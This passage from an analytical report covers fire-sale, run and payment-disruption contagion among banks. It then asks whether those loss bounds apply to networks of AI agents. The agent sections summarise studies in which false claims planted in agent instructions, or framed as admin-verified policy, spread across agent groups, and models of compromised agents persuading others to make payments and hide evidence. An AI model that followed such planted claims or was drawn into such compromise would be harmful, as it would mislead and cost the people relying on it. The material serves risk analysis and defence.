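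Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011), in *Vulnerable Banks*, extend the calculation to banks that hold different mixtures of assets. In their model, one round of sales costs the banks a total of

Σₙ AₙBₙrₙ × Σₖ mₙₖπₖHₖ

The first part is the amount that bank n sells, which is its assets A times its ratio of debt to net worth B times the fraction r of its assets that it has lost. For the bank above, this is 100 × 19 × 0.01 = 19. The second part is the loss caused by each unit sold, where m is the share of asset k in the bank's portfolio, π is the fall in that asset's price per unit sold, and H is all banks' total holdings of it. The formula uses holdings from before the sales, so it gives a first-round loss of 1 in the example instead of 0.8. It does not include debts between banks.

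Because these quantities multiply, it matters which banks hold which assets. A fall in an asset's price does more damage if highly leveraged banks own it. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that volatile assets that are hard to sell should be spread across many banks. Assets that are hard to sell but steady in value are safer in banks that hold only such assets, because losses on other assets then can't force their sale.

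Slides by Greenwood and colleagues use the example of Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank with a net worth of 17 billion euros and debts of 530 billion. It held 3.4 billion in Greek bonds and 15 billion in Italian bonds. If the Greek bonds had lost half their value, Dexia would have lost 1.7 billion and had to sell assets worth 53 billion to return to its original leverage. If it had sold assets in proportion to its holdings, about 1.5 billion of them would have been Italian bonds. Those sales would have lowered the price of Italian bonds, so the loss on Greek bonds would have led to losses for every other holder of Italian bonds.

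When Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to European banks in the debt crisis of 2010–11, the share prices of the banks it rated most vulnerable tended to fall more. Limiting the size of banks or merging the most exposed ones would have reduced the danger very little, but modest injections of capital into the banks whose sales did the most harm could have more than halved it.

The model assumes that banks return fully to their old leverage, sell assets in proportion to their holdings, and raise no new capital. A bank that goes only halfway back to its old leverage sells half as much, and one that sells its most liquid assets first depresses prices less. In support of the leverage rule, Greenwood and colleagues cite research by Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin, which found that American commercial banks keep their leverage roughly constant. But a bank with net worth to spare may accept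 higher leverage for a while.

In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain manage loans of crypto assets, borrowers have no such discretion. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) explains that these programs automatically sell a borrower's collateral once its value falls below a set threshold. The sales push prices down further, which can take other loans past their thresholds before anyone can intervene.

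### The build-up before 2008

In *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, Duarte and Eisenbach (2021) use this framework to track how vulnerable American bank holding companies were to fire sales from 1999 to 2016. They apply the same shock in every quarter and calculate what share of the banks' combined capital the resulting sales would destroy. They estimate how quickly each bank moves towards its target leverage, rather than assuming that it returns there at once.

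Their fire-sale index began to rise quickly in 2004, had more than doubled by the end of 2006, and reached three times its initial level in 2008. By 2015 it had settled at about 40 per cent of the initial level. The index rose before the crisis because it depends on balance sheets, which had been growing more fragile for years. Duarte and Jones's bound on losses from unpaid debts did not rise until the crisis, since it depends on default probabilities.

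Duarte and Eisenbach split the index into four factors that multiply:

- the size of the banking system relative to the wealth of potential buyers
- leverage
- the speed at which banks reduce their leverage after a loss
- the concentration of illiquid assets in banks that are large, highly leveraged and quick to sell

Concentration and the speed of adjustment account for 60 per cent of the index's growth up to the peak. Concentration rose by about a quarter between late 2002 and early 2007. The speed of adjustment was roughly constant until 2006 and then rose by more than half. For most of the period, the index was over 20 per cent higher than it would have been if all banks had been identical.

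The index is a more reliable guide to changes over time than to the size of losses, because nobody knows well how much sales lower prices. One study found that selling 10 billion dollars of corporate bonds lowers their prices by 0.075 per cent. Estimates for some other assets are far larger, and Duarte and Eisenbach know of none for bank loans, which make up much of what banks own. Their own early estimates show how much this uncertainty matters. In a February 2014 draft, they put the losses from fire sales after a 1 per cent shock at 21 per cent of commercial banks' capital and almost 60 per cent of broker-dealers' capital. A year later, they put broker-dealers' losses at 8 per cent on average and just over 12 per cent in the crisis, for a 1 per cent fall in the assets that broker-dealers financed with short-term secured loans (Duarte and Eisenbach 2015). They now set the index to 100 at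 the start and report only how it moves.

Results also differ between countries. *How vulnerable is the Canadian banking system to fire-sales?* (McKeown, 2017) uses a version of the same model and finds that Canadian banks could withstand all but the most extreme event because they had good assets, enough liquid assets, and enough capital. Fire sales can also start outside banks. *Non-Bank Financial Institutions and Banks' Fire-Sale Vulnerabilities* (Cetorelli, Landoni and Lu, 2023) studies the danger to American banks from fire sales in twelve other parts of the financial system.

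### When everyone needs cash at once

Banks may also have to sell because their debts are due and they lack the cash. The lower the price, the more each bank has to sell, and their combined sales push the price down further. *Robust Optimal Strategies for Early Liquidation in Financial Systems* (Ahn and Jiang, 2026) traces research on contagion through fire sales to Rodrigo Cifuentes, Gianluigi Ferrucci and Hyun Song Shin, who in 2005 worked out the price at which a market settles when regulation forces banks to sell. In such models, the price is another unknown that must be consistent with all the banks' sales, just as a clearing vector must be consistent with all their payments.

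Suppose two banks each need 20 in cash and own 30 units of an asset whose normal price is 1. The price falls by 0.005 for each unit that either bank sells.

| Banks that need 20 in cash | Units each must sell | Price | Loss on the units each sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.5 | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| Both | 27.6 | 0.72 | 7.6 |

The second bank's need for cash triples the first bank's loss, although neither owes the other anything. Their combined selling can also make both banks default. One bank could raise up to 25.5 by selling everything alone, but if both sell everything, each gets only 21. A bank that needs 25 can therefore pay its debts if it is the only seller, but not if the other bank also needs 25.

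Ahn and Jiang ask whether banks should sell some assets before their debts fall due. They look for the choice that gives a bank the best outcome when the other banks' early sales are the worst possible for it. In the simplest version, where the price recovers between the two dates, each bank should sell early half of what it would otherwise have had to sell. In the example, each would sell about 14 units early and 9 later, or 22.7 in all instead of 27.6. If the price recovers slowly, early sales by other banks make it better for a bank to sell less early. But beyond a certain point, the danger of an even lower price later outweighs this, and the bank should sell more early.

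### Does the buyer gain what the seller loses?

When the two banks sell at 0.72, they lose 15.3 on the units they sell. If the asset later returns to its normal price of 1, the buyers gain 15.3 and the banks recover their losses on the units they kept. This is a serious objection to adding fire-sale losses to the total damage, because fire sales, like debts between banks, can shift losses from one party to another without changing the total.

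But a recovery comes too late for a bank that fails while the price is low. The costs of its default are permanent, and the buyers' gains don't go to its creditors. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that prices fall because outside investors have a fixed amount of money and must take it out of other projects to buy what the banks are selling. If so, businesses that can't get funding bear part of the cost of a fire sale, and that part doesn't appear on any bank's balance sheet.

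The share of bank capital that a fire sale destroys is therefore a good measure of the danger to banks, but it can overstate the loss to society. In the example with leverage of 20, the banks' losses grew from 1 to 2.8, but the lasting damage could be close to zero if the price soon recovered and every bank survived.

### Together, the channels do more damage

Losses from unpaid debts and from fire sales use up the same net worth, so a bank that could survive either one may fail when both occur. In the five-bank network, suppose the centre loses 40, which leaves it 30 short of what it owes. Each outer bank loses 2.1 on its claim and survives, because its net worth is 5. Suppose instead that the centre pays in full but its sales lower the price of the outer banks' assets by 6 per cent. Each outer bank loses 3 and survives. If the shortfall and the price drop happen together, each outer bank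 loses 5.1, and all four fail.

Models that combine interbank loans with shared assets show the same effect in larger networks. *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion*, which Caccioli co-wrote, found that loans between Austrian banks caused few failures by themselves but contributed significantly once the banks also held the same assets. Ritter (2019), in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for large random networks, where the two channels can greatly strengthen each other. This suggests that testing each channel separately and adding up the results can badly understate the danger.

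Nan Chen, Xin Liu and David Yao (2016) propose a way to separate the effects. Their network multiplier measures how far unpaid debts spread a loss, and their liquidity amplifier measures how much worse fire sales become when assets are hard to sell. In the five-bank network, the centre's multiplier is its node depth, so connectivity limits it. Connectivity doesn't limit the liquidity amplifier, because that depends on the market for the assets.

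The timing of losses also matters. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (Li and Yang, 2026) simulates banks that lend to one another and hold similar bonds. Accounting rules let banks record bonds at cost if they intend to hold them to maturity, so a fall in their market value does not reduce reported capital. If withdrawals by depositors force a bank to sell the bonds, the whole loss appears at once. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

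When the simulated banks took their losses all at once, an average of 12 defaulted. When the same losses came in two instalments, the average fell to 1.7, and with three it was below 0.1, because banks could reduce their risks between instalments. Raising the correlation between the banks' assets from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the average number of defaults from about 12 to more than 58.

### Lenders who want their money back

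Unpaid debts harm creditors, but lenders also harm debtors when they withdraw funding. Banks are exposed to withdrawals because they borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. If enough lenders want their money back at once, a bank may have to sell assets for less than they are worth, and the losses can make a solvent bank insolvent.

In the five-bank network, defaults at the outer banks cannot hurt the centre, but those banks could still bankrupt it by demanding the 40 it owes them, even if it had lost nothing beforehand. If the centre has no cash and can sell its assets only at a discount of 20 per cent, it must sell assets worth 50 to raise the 40, which wipes out its net worth of 10. At a discount of 25 per cent, it would have assets of 96.7 left against debts of 100 to its outside creditors.

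The centre's connectivity, β = 2/7, is also the share of its funding that other banks can withdraw. Depositors outside the network can run too, so a low β does not protect a bank against a run.

Runs can spread from lender to borrower, the opposite direction from defaults. Ritter describes how a bank that is short of cash calls in its loans or refuses to renew them. This leaves its borrowers short of cash, and they may then do the same to their own borrowers. This is one form of liquidity hoarding, in which banks hold on to cash they would normally lend or pay out. Hoarding can be sensible for each bank and still harm them all. A central bank can stop the process by lending against assets at their normal value. In the five-bank case, a loan of 40 would let the centre pay the outer banks without selling anything.

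### Payments that do not arrive

Delaying even a single day's payments can have large effects. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) studies what would happen if a cyber attack stopped a large American bank from making payments. It uses 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which then handled about 2.8 trillion dollars a day. The five most active banks sent almost half of that amount.

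The main scenario lasts one day. The attacked bank can't send payments but still receives them, because Fedwire credits its account automatically even if the bank's own systems are down. All other banks make the payments they actually made that day. Eisenbach and colleagues then recalculate each bank's end-of-day balance at the Federal Reserve, and call a bank impaired if its balance is more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days.

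On average, an attack on one of the top five banks impairs 6 per cent of the other institutions. The impaired institutions hold 38 per cent of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank's own (31 per cent in the version Eisenbach and colleagues published in 2022). They tend to be very large because large banks send most of their payments to one another.

The money the other banks are missing is in the attacked bank's account or was never sent, so no bank need be any poorer once payments resume. An impaired bank has much less cash than usual, but it has not failed. It may still have plenty, and it can borrow from the Federal Reserve. The 38 per cent therefore measures how widely a disruption would be felt, not how many banks would fail. Banks could become insolvent if the payments never arrived, for example because the attack had destroyed the attacked bank's records. At one in twenty of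 the impaired banks, the missing sum was at least 37 per cent of core capital.

In a second scenario, each bank reacts by stopping payments for the rest of the day once its payments exceed its receipts by more than they ever did in 2018. This preserves its own cash but deprives other banks of incoming payments. The effect on the number of impaired banks is small, about 1 per cent, but far fewer payments go through. On average, the banks that were not attacked hold back payments worth three quarters of US daily GDP. With the attacked bank's missing payments included, the total can exceed 2.5 times daily GDP.

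An attacker could also do more damage by choosing the day. The impact is about 11 per cent larger than average on days when payments are predictably heavy, and 63 per cent larger on the worst day for each bank. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, attackers could have impaired one of the top five banks by disabling a well-chosen group of banks with less than 10 billion dollars in assets each. When small branches of foreign banks are included, this was possible on 180 days, and on half of those days it required disabling no more than two institutions.

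A crisis makes these effects worse. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeats the exercise for 2020. In late February and early March, as the pandemic shook financial markets, an attack on one of the top five banks would have had about 50 per cent more impact than in the rest of the year. If it had lasted five days instead of one, the other banks' shortfall would have grown from 160 billion dollars to roughly 1.5 trillion. The danger began to decline in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of cash. The paper also cites research on a real attack on an American financial service provider, which found the same basic pattern.

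Several banks can also become unable to pay at the same time because they depend on the same supplier. When Eisenbach and colleagues simulated disabling all the clients of one technology provider that serves several large and medium-sized banks, an average of 60 per cent of bank assets was affected. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, 2026) combines similar measures with data on about 5,000 financial and technology firms to track the risk from quarter to quarter. It weights each financial firm by how much harm its failure would do, through missed payments or through sales of assets that others also hold. The technology suppliers that contribute most to the risk include Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple, which could disrupt many banks at once even if they owed them nothing.

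## Whether the premises of the bounds hold for AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as writing code, searching the web or making payments. Agents often work in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread between them somewhat as a loss spreads between banks. If the Glasserman–Young bounds applied to such groups, operators could put an upper bound on the damage from a mistake without knowing which agents use which outputs.

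The bounds rely on four facts about debts: net worth absorbs losses first, all losses are sums of money, a bank cannot lose more outside assets than it has, and creditors split any shortfall. AI agents have rough substitutes for some of these, but nothing divides a wrong output among the agents that read it.

### Why agents have no capital

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* why agents have nothing that works like a bank's capital. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. Their monograph is a preliminary draft, dated August 2026 and posted online in October.

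Capital works partly because it is measured in the same unit as the losses it covers. An agent might leak a customer's records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation, all in one session. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert these harms into a single number, and that choosing a conversion rate anyway only hides a value judgement.

A dollar of capital also offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. Operators of agents rely instead on human review, the ability to undo actions, limits on permissions, and kill switches. These safeguards cannot replace one another, since spare reviewing time does not make a payment reversible. They also cannot be added together like money, because review stops an unpredictable share of harmful actions and a kill switch helps only if someone uses it in time.

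Finally, nobody can take back leaked data, whereas a later gain can offset a loss of money. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, meaning that the agent must be unable to take the action. They prove that no amount of spending on detection and reversal can bring such harm within an acceptable limit, but the proof assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. This assumption is strong, because a company can require a person to approve every large payment before it goes out. The assumption could still hold if such approval counts as prevention rather than review.

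The lack of a common unit matters less when a group of agents has one narrow task. For a group that answers questions, the number of wrong outputs is a workable measure of loss, although some wrong outputs do far more harm than others.

The missing buffer is harder to replace. The closest thing an agent has to net worth is the ability to reject bad input. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent built on a large language model typically accepts a flawed input as a valid premise, where a human colleague might question it. Even an agent that catches 90 per cent of errors passes on the other 10 per cent in full, whereas a bank passes on only the part of a loss that exceeds its net worth. However, losses use up a bank's net worth, while an agent that has caught one error is no worse at catching the next.

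Voting comes closer to a true buffer. An agent that takes the majority answer from three others ignores a single wrong answer but accepts one that two of them give. This protects it only if the three make their mistakes independently. If two of them have read the same wrong output and repeat it, that one mistake decides the vote.

### What replaces recovery and exposure

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money the lender would then lose, and the amount at stake. Nagaraj and Lee build a similar formula for a single agent:

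expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

If an agent has a chance h of doing something harmful at each step and takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1 per cent, this is 9.5 per cent for 100 steps and 63 per cent for 1,000. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is recoverability, the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then undoing it. If those chances are 80 and 50 per cent, ψ is 40 per cent and severity is 60 per cent of the size of the harm. Blast radius is how much the action can reach, in records, accounts, systems or money.

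The three factors tend to rise together, because an attacker who tricks an agent into a harmful action may also hide the evidence and gain access to more systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the three factors' averages. They stress that their numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real deployment, so the example shows that multiplying averages can understate the harm, but not by how much in practice.

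Blast radius is also the nearest counterpart to a bank's outside assets, which cap what the bank can lose and pass on. An agent limited to 50 payments a day of up to 100 dollars each can directly lose at most 5,000 dollars a day. But it may do more harm through other agents. Even an agent with no access to money can misread an invoice, and a payment agent with a much higher limit can act on the misreading. A bank's contagion index depends only on its own balance sheet, whereas the harm an agent can cause depends on the permissions of every agent that uses its output, directly or through others. Nagaraj and Lee add that normally unused permissions should count too, because an attack may use them.

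### A shortfall is split, but an error is copied

Suppose a bank fails to pay 12 that it owes to other banks. Its creditors lose 12 in total, whether three lose 4 each or six lose 2 each. But if an agent reports a wrong figure, every agent that reads it receives the whole error, so the total error grows with the number of readers.

A bank's outside creditors bear part of its shortfall, but a person outside the group who reads an agent's wrong answer doesn't make it any less wrong for the other agents. The dissipation rate, on which the bound in Theorem 3 depends, therefore has no direct counterpart among agents. Errors leave a group of agents only when someone corrects or ignores them. This gives agents an advantage, because an error caught early may do almost no harm, while a loss on a debt always falls on somebody.

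The series that limits node depth can also limit copying. Suppose each output has at most k readers, and each reader has at most a probability q of repeating the error in its own output. One wrong output then leads to at most qk more on average, those lead to at most (qk)², and so on. If qk is below 1, the expected total is at most

1 + qk + (qk)² + (qk)³ + … = 1/(1 − qk)

This is the limit on node depth, 1/(1 − β+), with qk in place of β+. Unlike β+, however, qk can exceed 1.

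| Readers of each output (k) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 5 | no limit |
| 5 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If q is 0.2 and each output has three readers, the total is at most 2.5 times the first error. With five readers, qk reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a limit, though the number of agents still limits the total. If readers split each error among themselves, as creditors split a shortfall, the total for the same q would be at most 1.25 times the first error, however many readers there were.

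The formula assumes that a second copy of an error adds no more to the risk than the first. This can fail if agents treat repetition as confirmation. The agent that follows the majority of three inputs has a q of zero for a single wrong input, so under the formula errors would never spread, but the agent adopts an error as soon as two inputs contain it.

Readers can sometimes restore the division by averaging their sources. Suppose every agent estimates a number, has k readers and k sources, and gives half the weight to its own work and half to the average of its sources. An error of 1 in one output then shifts each reader's estimate by 1/(2k), so the total error across the group is at most twice the original error, however large k is. This doesn't work for an instruction or a person's name, because agents cannot average them.

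Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive the contrast between splitting and copying in a fuller model, in which agents can also reject or correct a false claim. If every link carries the same exposure, adding links makes it easier for an error to start spreading. If each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, the threshold at which an error starts to spread does not depend on the number of links. In their simulations of groups of 32 agents, with the same exposure on every link and agents adopting a third of the false claims that reached them, the chance that an error spread to at least seven agents was 4.6 per cent with 16 links per agent and 19.6 per cent with 30.

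Unlike debts, links between agents also have the benefit of letting them compare answers. If each answer is right 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an agent needs answers from 16 neighbours before a majority vote is right 90 per cent of the time. Niu and colleagues show that comparing enough answers can conflict with containing errors. With the exposure they assume for each link, no network achieves both if agents adopt two thirds of the false claims they receive, but some networks do if agents adopt only a third.

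### How far errors spread in experiments

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. The study put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

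An ordinary mistake would probably have spread less, because this error was in the first agent's standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues simply inserted a false claim into the agents' messages, it seldom reached the final result, except in one setting where it did so in 47 per cent of tasks. Presenting the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator raised the rate to between 85 and 100 per cent in five of the frameworks. So q depends heavily on how the error is worded and is not a fixed property of an agent.

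To explain the spread, Xie and colleagues use a model with two probabilities. In each round, an agent adopts an error from a given source with probability β (unrelated to a bank's connectivity) and drops an error it has already adopted with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents read which. If every agent has k readers and k sources, ρ(A) is simply k. An agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average, so it passes it on to about βk/δ others while the error is still rare. This ratio plays the same role as qk. For decentralized groups, Xie and colleagues estimate a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025, which makes β/δ about 15. The error would therefore grow even if each agent had only one reader, because agents hardly ever dropped it once they had adopted it.

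The condition can also miss a danger. In a one-way chain, no output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. But an error can still pass from agent to agent down the whole chain, as it did in the chain-shaped workflows that Xie and colleagues tested. DebtRank's eigenvalue had the same limitation in the five-bank network. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

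Niu and colleagues tested the effect of extra readers with six copies of the model grok-4.3 and 36 invented tasks. They gave one agent a false claim and told the others that this agent's report was 80 per cent reliable. Each of the others also had its own correct source, with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 per cent.

| Readers of each agent | Agents that adopted the claim directly from the first | Share of the other agents that ever adopted it |
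|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The number of direct adoptions rose in proportion to the number of readers, as the copying argument predicts. But a third of readers adopted the claim in every network only because Niu and colleagues had given two of the six agents a source less reliable than 80 per cent. The agents followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how readily agents believe false claims in ordinary use. The results also illustrate how using an average adoption rate can mislead. With five readers, qk was 1.67, so the formula gave no limit, yet two thirds of the other agents never adopted the claim because they had better sources and each agent decided only once.

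*Contagion Networks* (2026) measures a related effect, how far one agent's preferences in judging answers shift another's. Among three agents, the coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Each agent could influence two others, so its total influence was at most about 0.6, too little for a shift to keep growing. The figures come from only two runs, and agents that judged answers by coin flips produced an average coefficient of 0.13, so much of the measured effect may be noise.

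In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) predict the spread of errors with a series much like the one for node depth. They measure how strongly each agent's output responds to errors in its input, then add up the effects along every path through the group. Each agent works only a set number of times, so the series is finite and needs no condition like qk < 1. The predicted ranking of set-ups by sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simple regression.

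The method requires knowing which agents read which outputs, and the Glasserman–Young bounds were designed to avoid needing that kind of information. Getting it is less of an obstacle for agents than for banks, since a company that runs its own group of agents can record every message, but it becomes an obstacle when the agents belong to different companies.

As with losses at banks, errors in these experiments did far more harm when they reached every agent directly than when they had to spread from one. A factual error in a single agent's input lowered the accuracy of the group's final answers by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same error in an input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

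### Do groups make more errors than single agents?

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives an upper limit on the probability that a task fails when each agent does a different part of it. If each of n agents makes an error with probability p, and one uncaught error ruins the result, the task fails with probability at most np. The group is therefore at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent doing one part. If a central reviewer catches a share d of the errors, this factor falls from n to n(1 − d).

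With three agents and a p of 10 per cent, the task fails 27.1 per cent of the time without a reviewer and 14.3 per cent of the time if a reviewer catches half the errors. These rates are 2.71 and 1.43 times p, against limits of 3 and 1.5. The group fails more often than a single agent only because it has more chances to make a mistake, since no error spreads between agents in this calculation. The ratio is therefore not amplification as defined for banks, which compares the same nodes with and without links.

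Banu assumes that the agents make their errors independently. The exact figures depend on this assumption, but the limits do not, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The limits do require that each part has an error no more often than p, and this fails if agents copy from one another. Suppose any agent's mistake ends up in all three outputs, and the reviewer has a separate 50 per cent chance of catching each copy. At least one copy then gets through 87.5 per cent of the time, so the task fails 23.7 per cent of the time, above the limit of 15 per cent. A reviewer who looks for disagreements would do even worse, because all three outputs would contain the same mistake.

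Banu compares the limits with two widely quoted figures from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reports "error amplification" of 17.2 times for agents that work independently and 4.4 times for agents under a central coordinator. Banu describes these figures as ratios of error rates and warns against plugging them into the formulas. But a 2026 revision of the paper defines them as a measure of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the amount of text the agents process.

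The study itself is large and carefully controlled. It covers 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now more than a year old. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, the tools and the total computing budget the same while they compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents never communicate, and the system merely joins their outputs together. Centralized groups have a coordinator that checks the work, decentralized ones debate, and hybrid ones do both. The error ratios below follow from the average success rates:

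| Arrangement | Success rate | Error rate relative to a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of these error rates. A single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time, so even a group that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The figure also cannot measure contagion between agents, because agents in independent groups never see one another's work.

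The reported amplification also explains little of the difference in success. In Kim and colleagues' regression, neither amplification by itself nor its interaction with the number of tools had a significant effect, though its interaction with the single agent's success rate did. The kind of task mattered much more. In financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts of a question, centralized groups did 81 per cent better than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depended on the one before, independent groups did 70 per cent worse.

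## Which amplifying mechanisms have counterparts among AI agents

Banks' losses can exceed the Glasserman–Young bounds when shocks are concentrated, default is costly, creditors lose confidence early, banks must sell assets in a hurry, or banks cannot get cash in time. Something like each of these could happen in a group of AI agents. It would count as amplification only if the agents' ties made the total harm larger than the same faults would cause if the agents worked separately. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but most evidence on shared resources comes from simulated offices and servers, and the claims about irreversible harm rest on mathematical models.

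### One fault in many agents

Agents at different companies may run on the same model, so a single bad update can make them all fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents does not dilute this risk. In their example, each agent has ordinary losses of its own that average 0.15, and loses a further 1 whenever a shared fault occurs, which is 3 per cent of the time. The expected loss per agent is therefore 0.18. As a measure of risk, they use the average loss per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases. In a large group this approaches

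μ + Mp/(1 − τ) = 0.15 + 1 × 0.03/0.05 = 0.75

Here μ is the average ordinary loss, M is the size of the shared loss, p is its probability, and 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst. The ordinary losses average out as the group grows, but the shared fault is present in three in five of the worst cases, however many agents there are. Without the shared fault, the figure would fall towards 0.15. The numbers are illustrative, but the result holds generally for shocks of this kind.

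A fault shared by many agents makes the initial shock much larger when it comes, but this is not amplification, because it need not raise the share of the damage that comes from the network. Suppose 100 agents each have a 3 per cent chance of losing 1 on any given day. If their faults are independent, the group loses about 3 on a typical day. If they all share one fault, the group loses 100 on about one day in 33 and nothing on the others. The average daily loss is 3 in both cases, and if no agent uses another's output, the network adds nothing to it. Theorem 3 allows for such shocks because it does not require losses to be independent.

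That share does rise if the fault also weakens the checks between agents, much as a downturn can use up creditors' net worth before their debtor fails. A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the writer may overlook the mistakes it should catch. Reviewing with a different model helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

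P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If both models have the same rate p, dividing by p gives the probability that the second accepts a false claim that the first has already accepted:

q = p + ρ(1 − p)

In the last section, q was the chance that a reader repeats an error. If the error rate p is 20 per cent and errors are independent, q is also 20 per cent. It rises to 41 per cent if the correlation ρ is 0.26 and to 49 per cent if ρ is 0.36. With two readers for each output (k = 2), qk rises from 0.4 to about 0.8 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. The formula for the spread of errors stops giving a limit when qk reaches 1.

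Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations used in this example in 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Mixing families reduced how often both models accepted a false claim only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The effect was small because correlation accounts for only about half of these shared errors. The rest come from each model's own error rate, so a more accurate reviewer can help more than a less similar one.

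Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The models in that study are now old, but the trend suggests that newer ones may agree on wrong answers even more often.

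Comparing models in pairs can also understate the chance that they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2 per cent), so no vote among the models could have produced the right answer. The correlations between pairs predicted only about seven such problems (2.1 per cent). The excess of about ten problems is enough to show that pairwise figures can mislead, but too small to show by how much.

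Choosing dissimilar models reduces the overlap. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar 38 models were by testing whether their answers to everyday prompts took up less space when compressed together than separately. Groups of five models that were dissimilar by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. In all four studies the models answered separately, so the results show how much their initial errors overlap, but not whether errors pass from one agent to another.

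### Faults that pass from agent to agent

Nagaraj and Lee model the spread itself as an epidemic. Each agent has k connections on average, placed at random, and a compromised agent compromises each neighbour with probability q. If qk is below 1, an outbreak stays small. If it is above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible, and when one occurs it reaches a share S of the group that satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−qkS)

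S is 31 per cent when qk is 1.2, 64 per cent when it is 1.6 and 80 per cent when it is 2. Dividing the group into four isolated parts would reduce the last figure to 20 per cent, as long as the outbreak starts in only one of them. A shared model can raise q, because an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the next. The common exposure then increases both the initial shock and the network's contribution.

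Using different models is a weaker defence if agents can persuade each other to take harmful actions. For example, a compromised agent might ask another to make a payment, which the second agent would make using its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second set of links. If technical links give a qk of 0.8 and persuasion gives 0.4, neither could sustain a large outbreak alone, but their sum of 1.2 could. Adding them is correct only if a persuaded agent can spread the attack through both kinds of link. The model's probabilities are also not estimates from real systems. Still, the mechanism resembles the contagious links in models of bank failure, where each failure can bring down more than one other bank.

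### Crowding onto a shared resource

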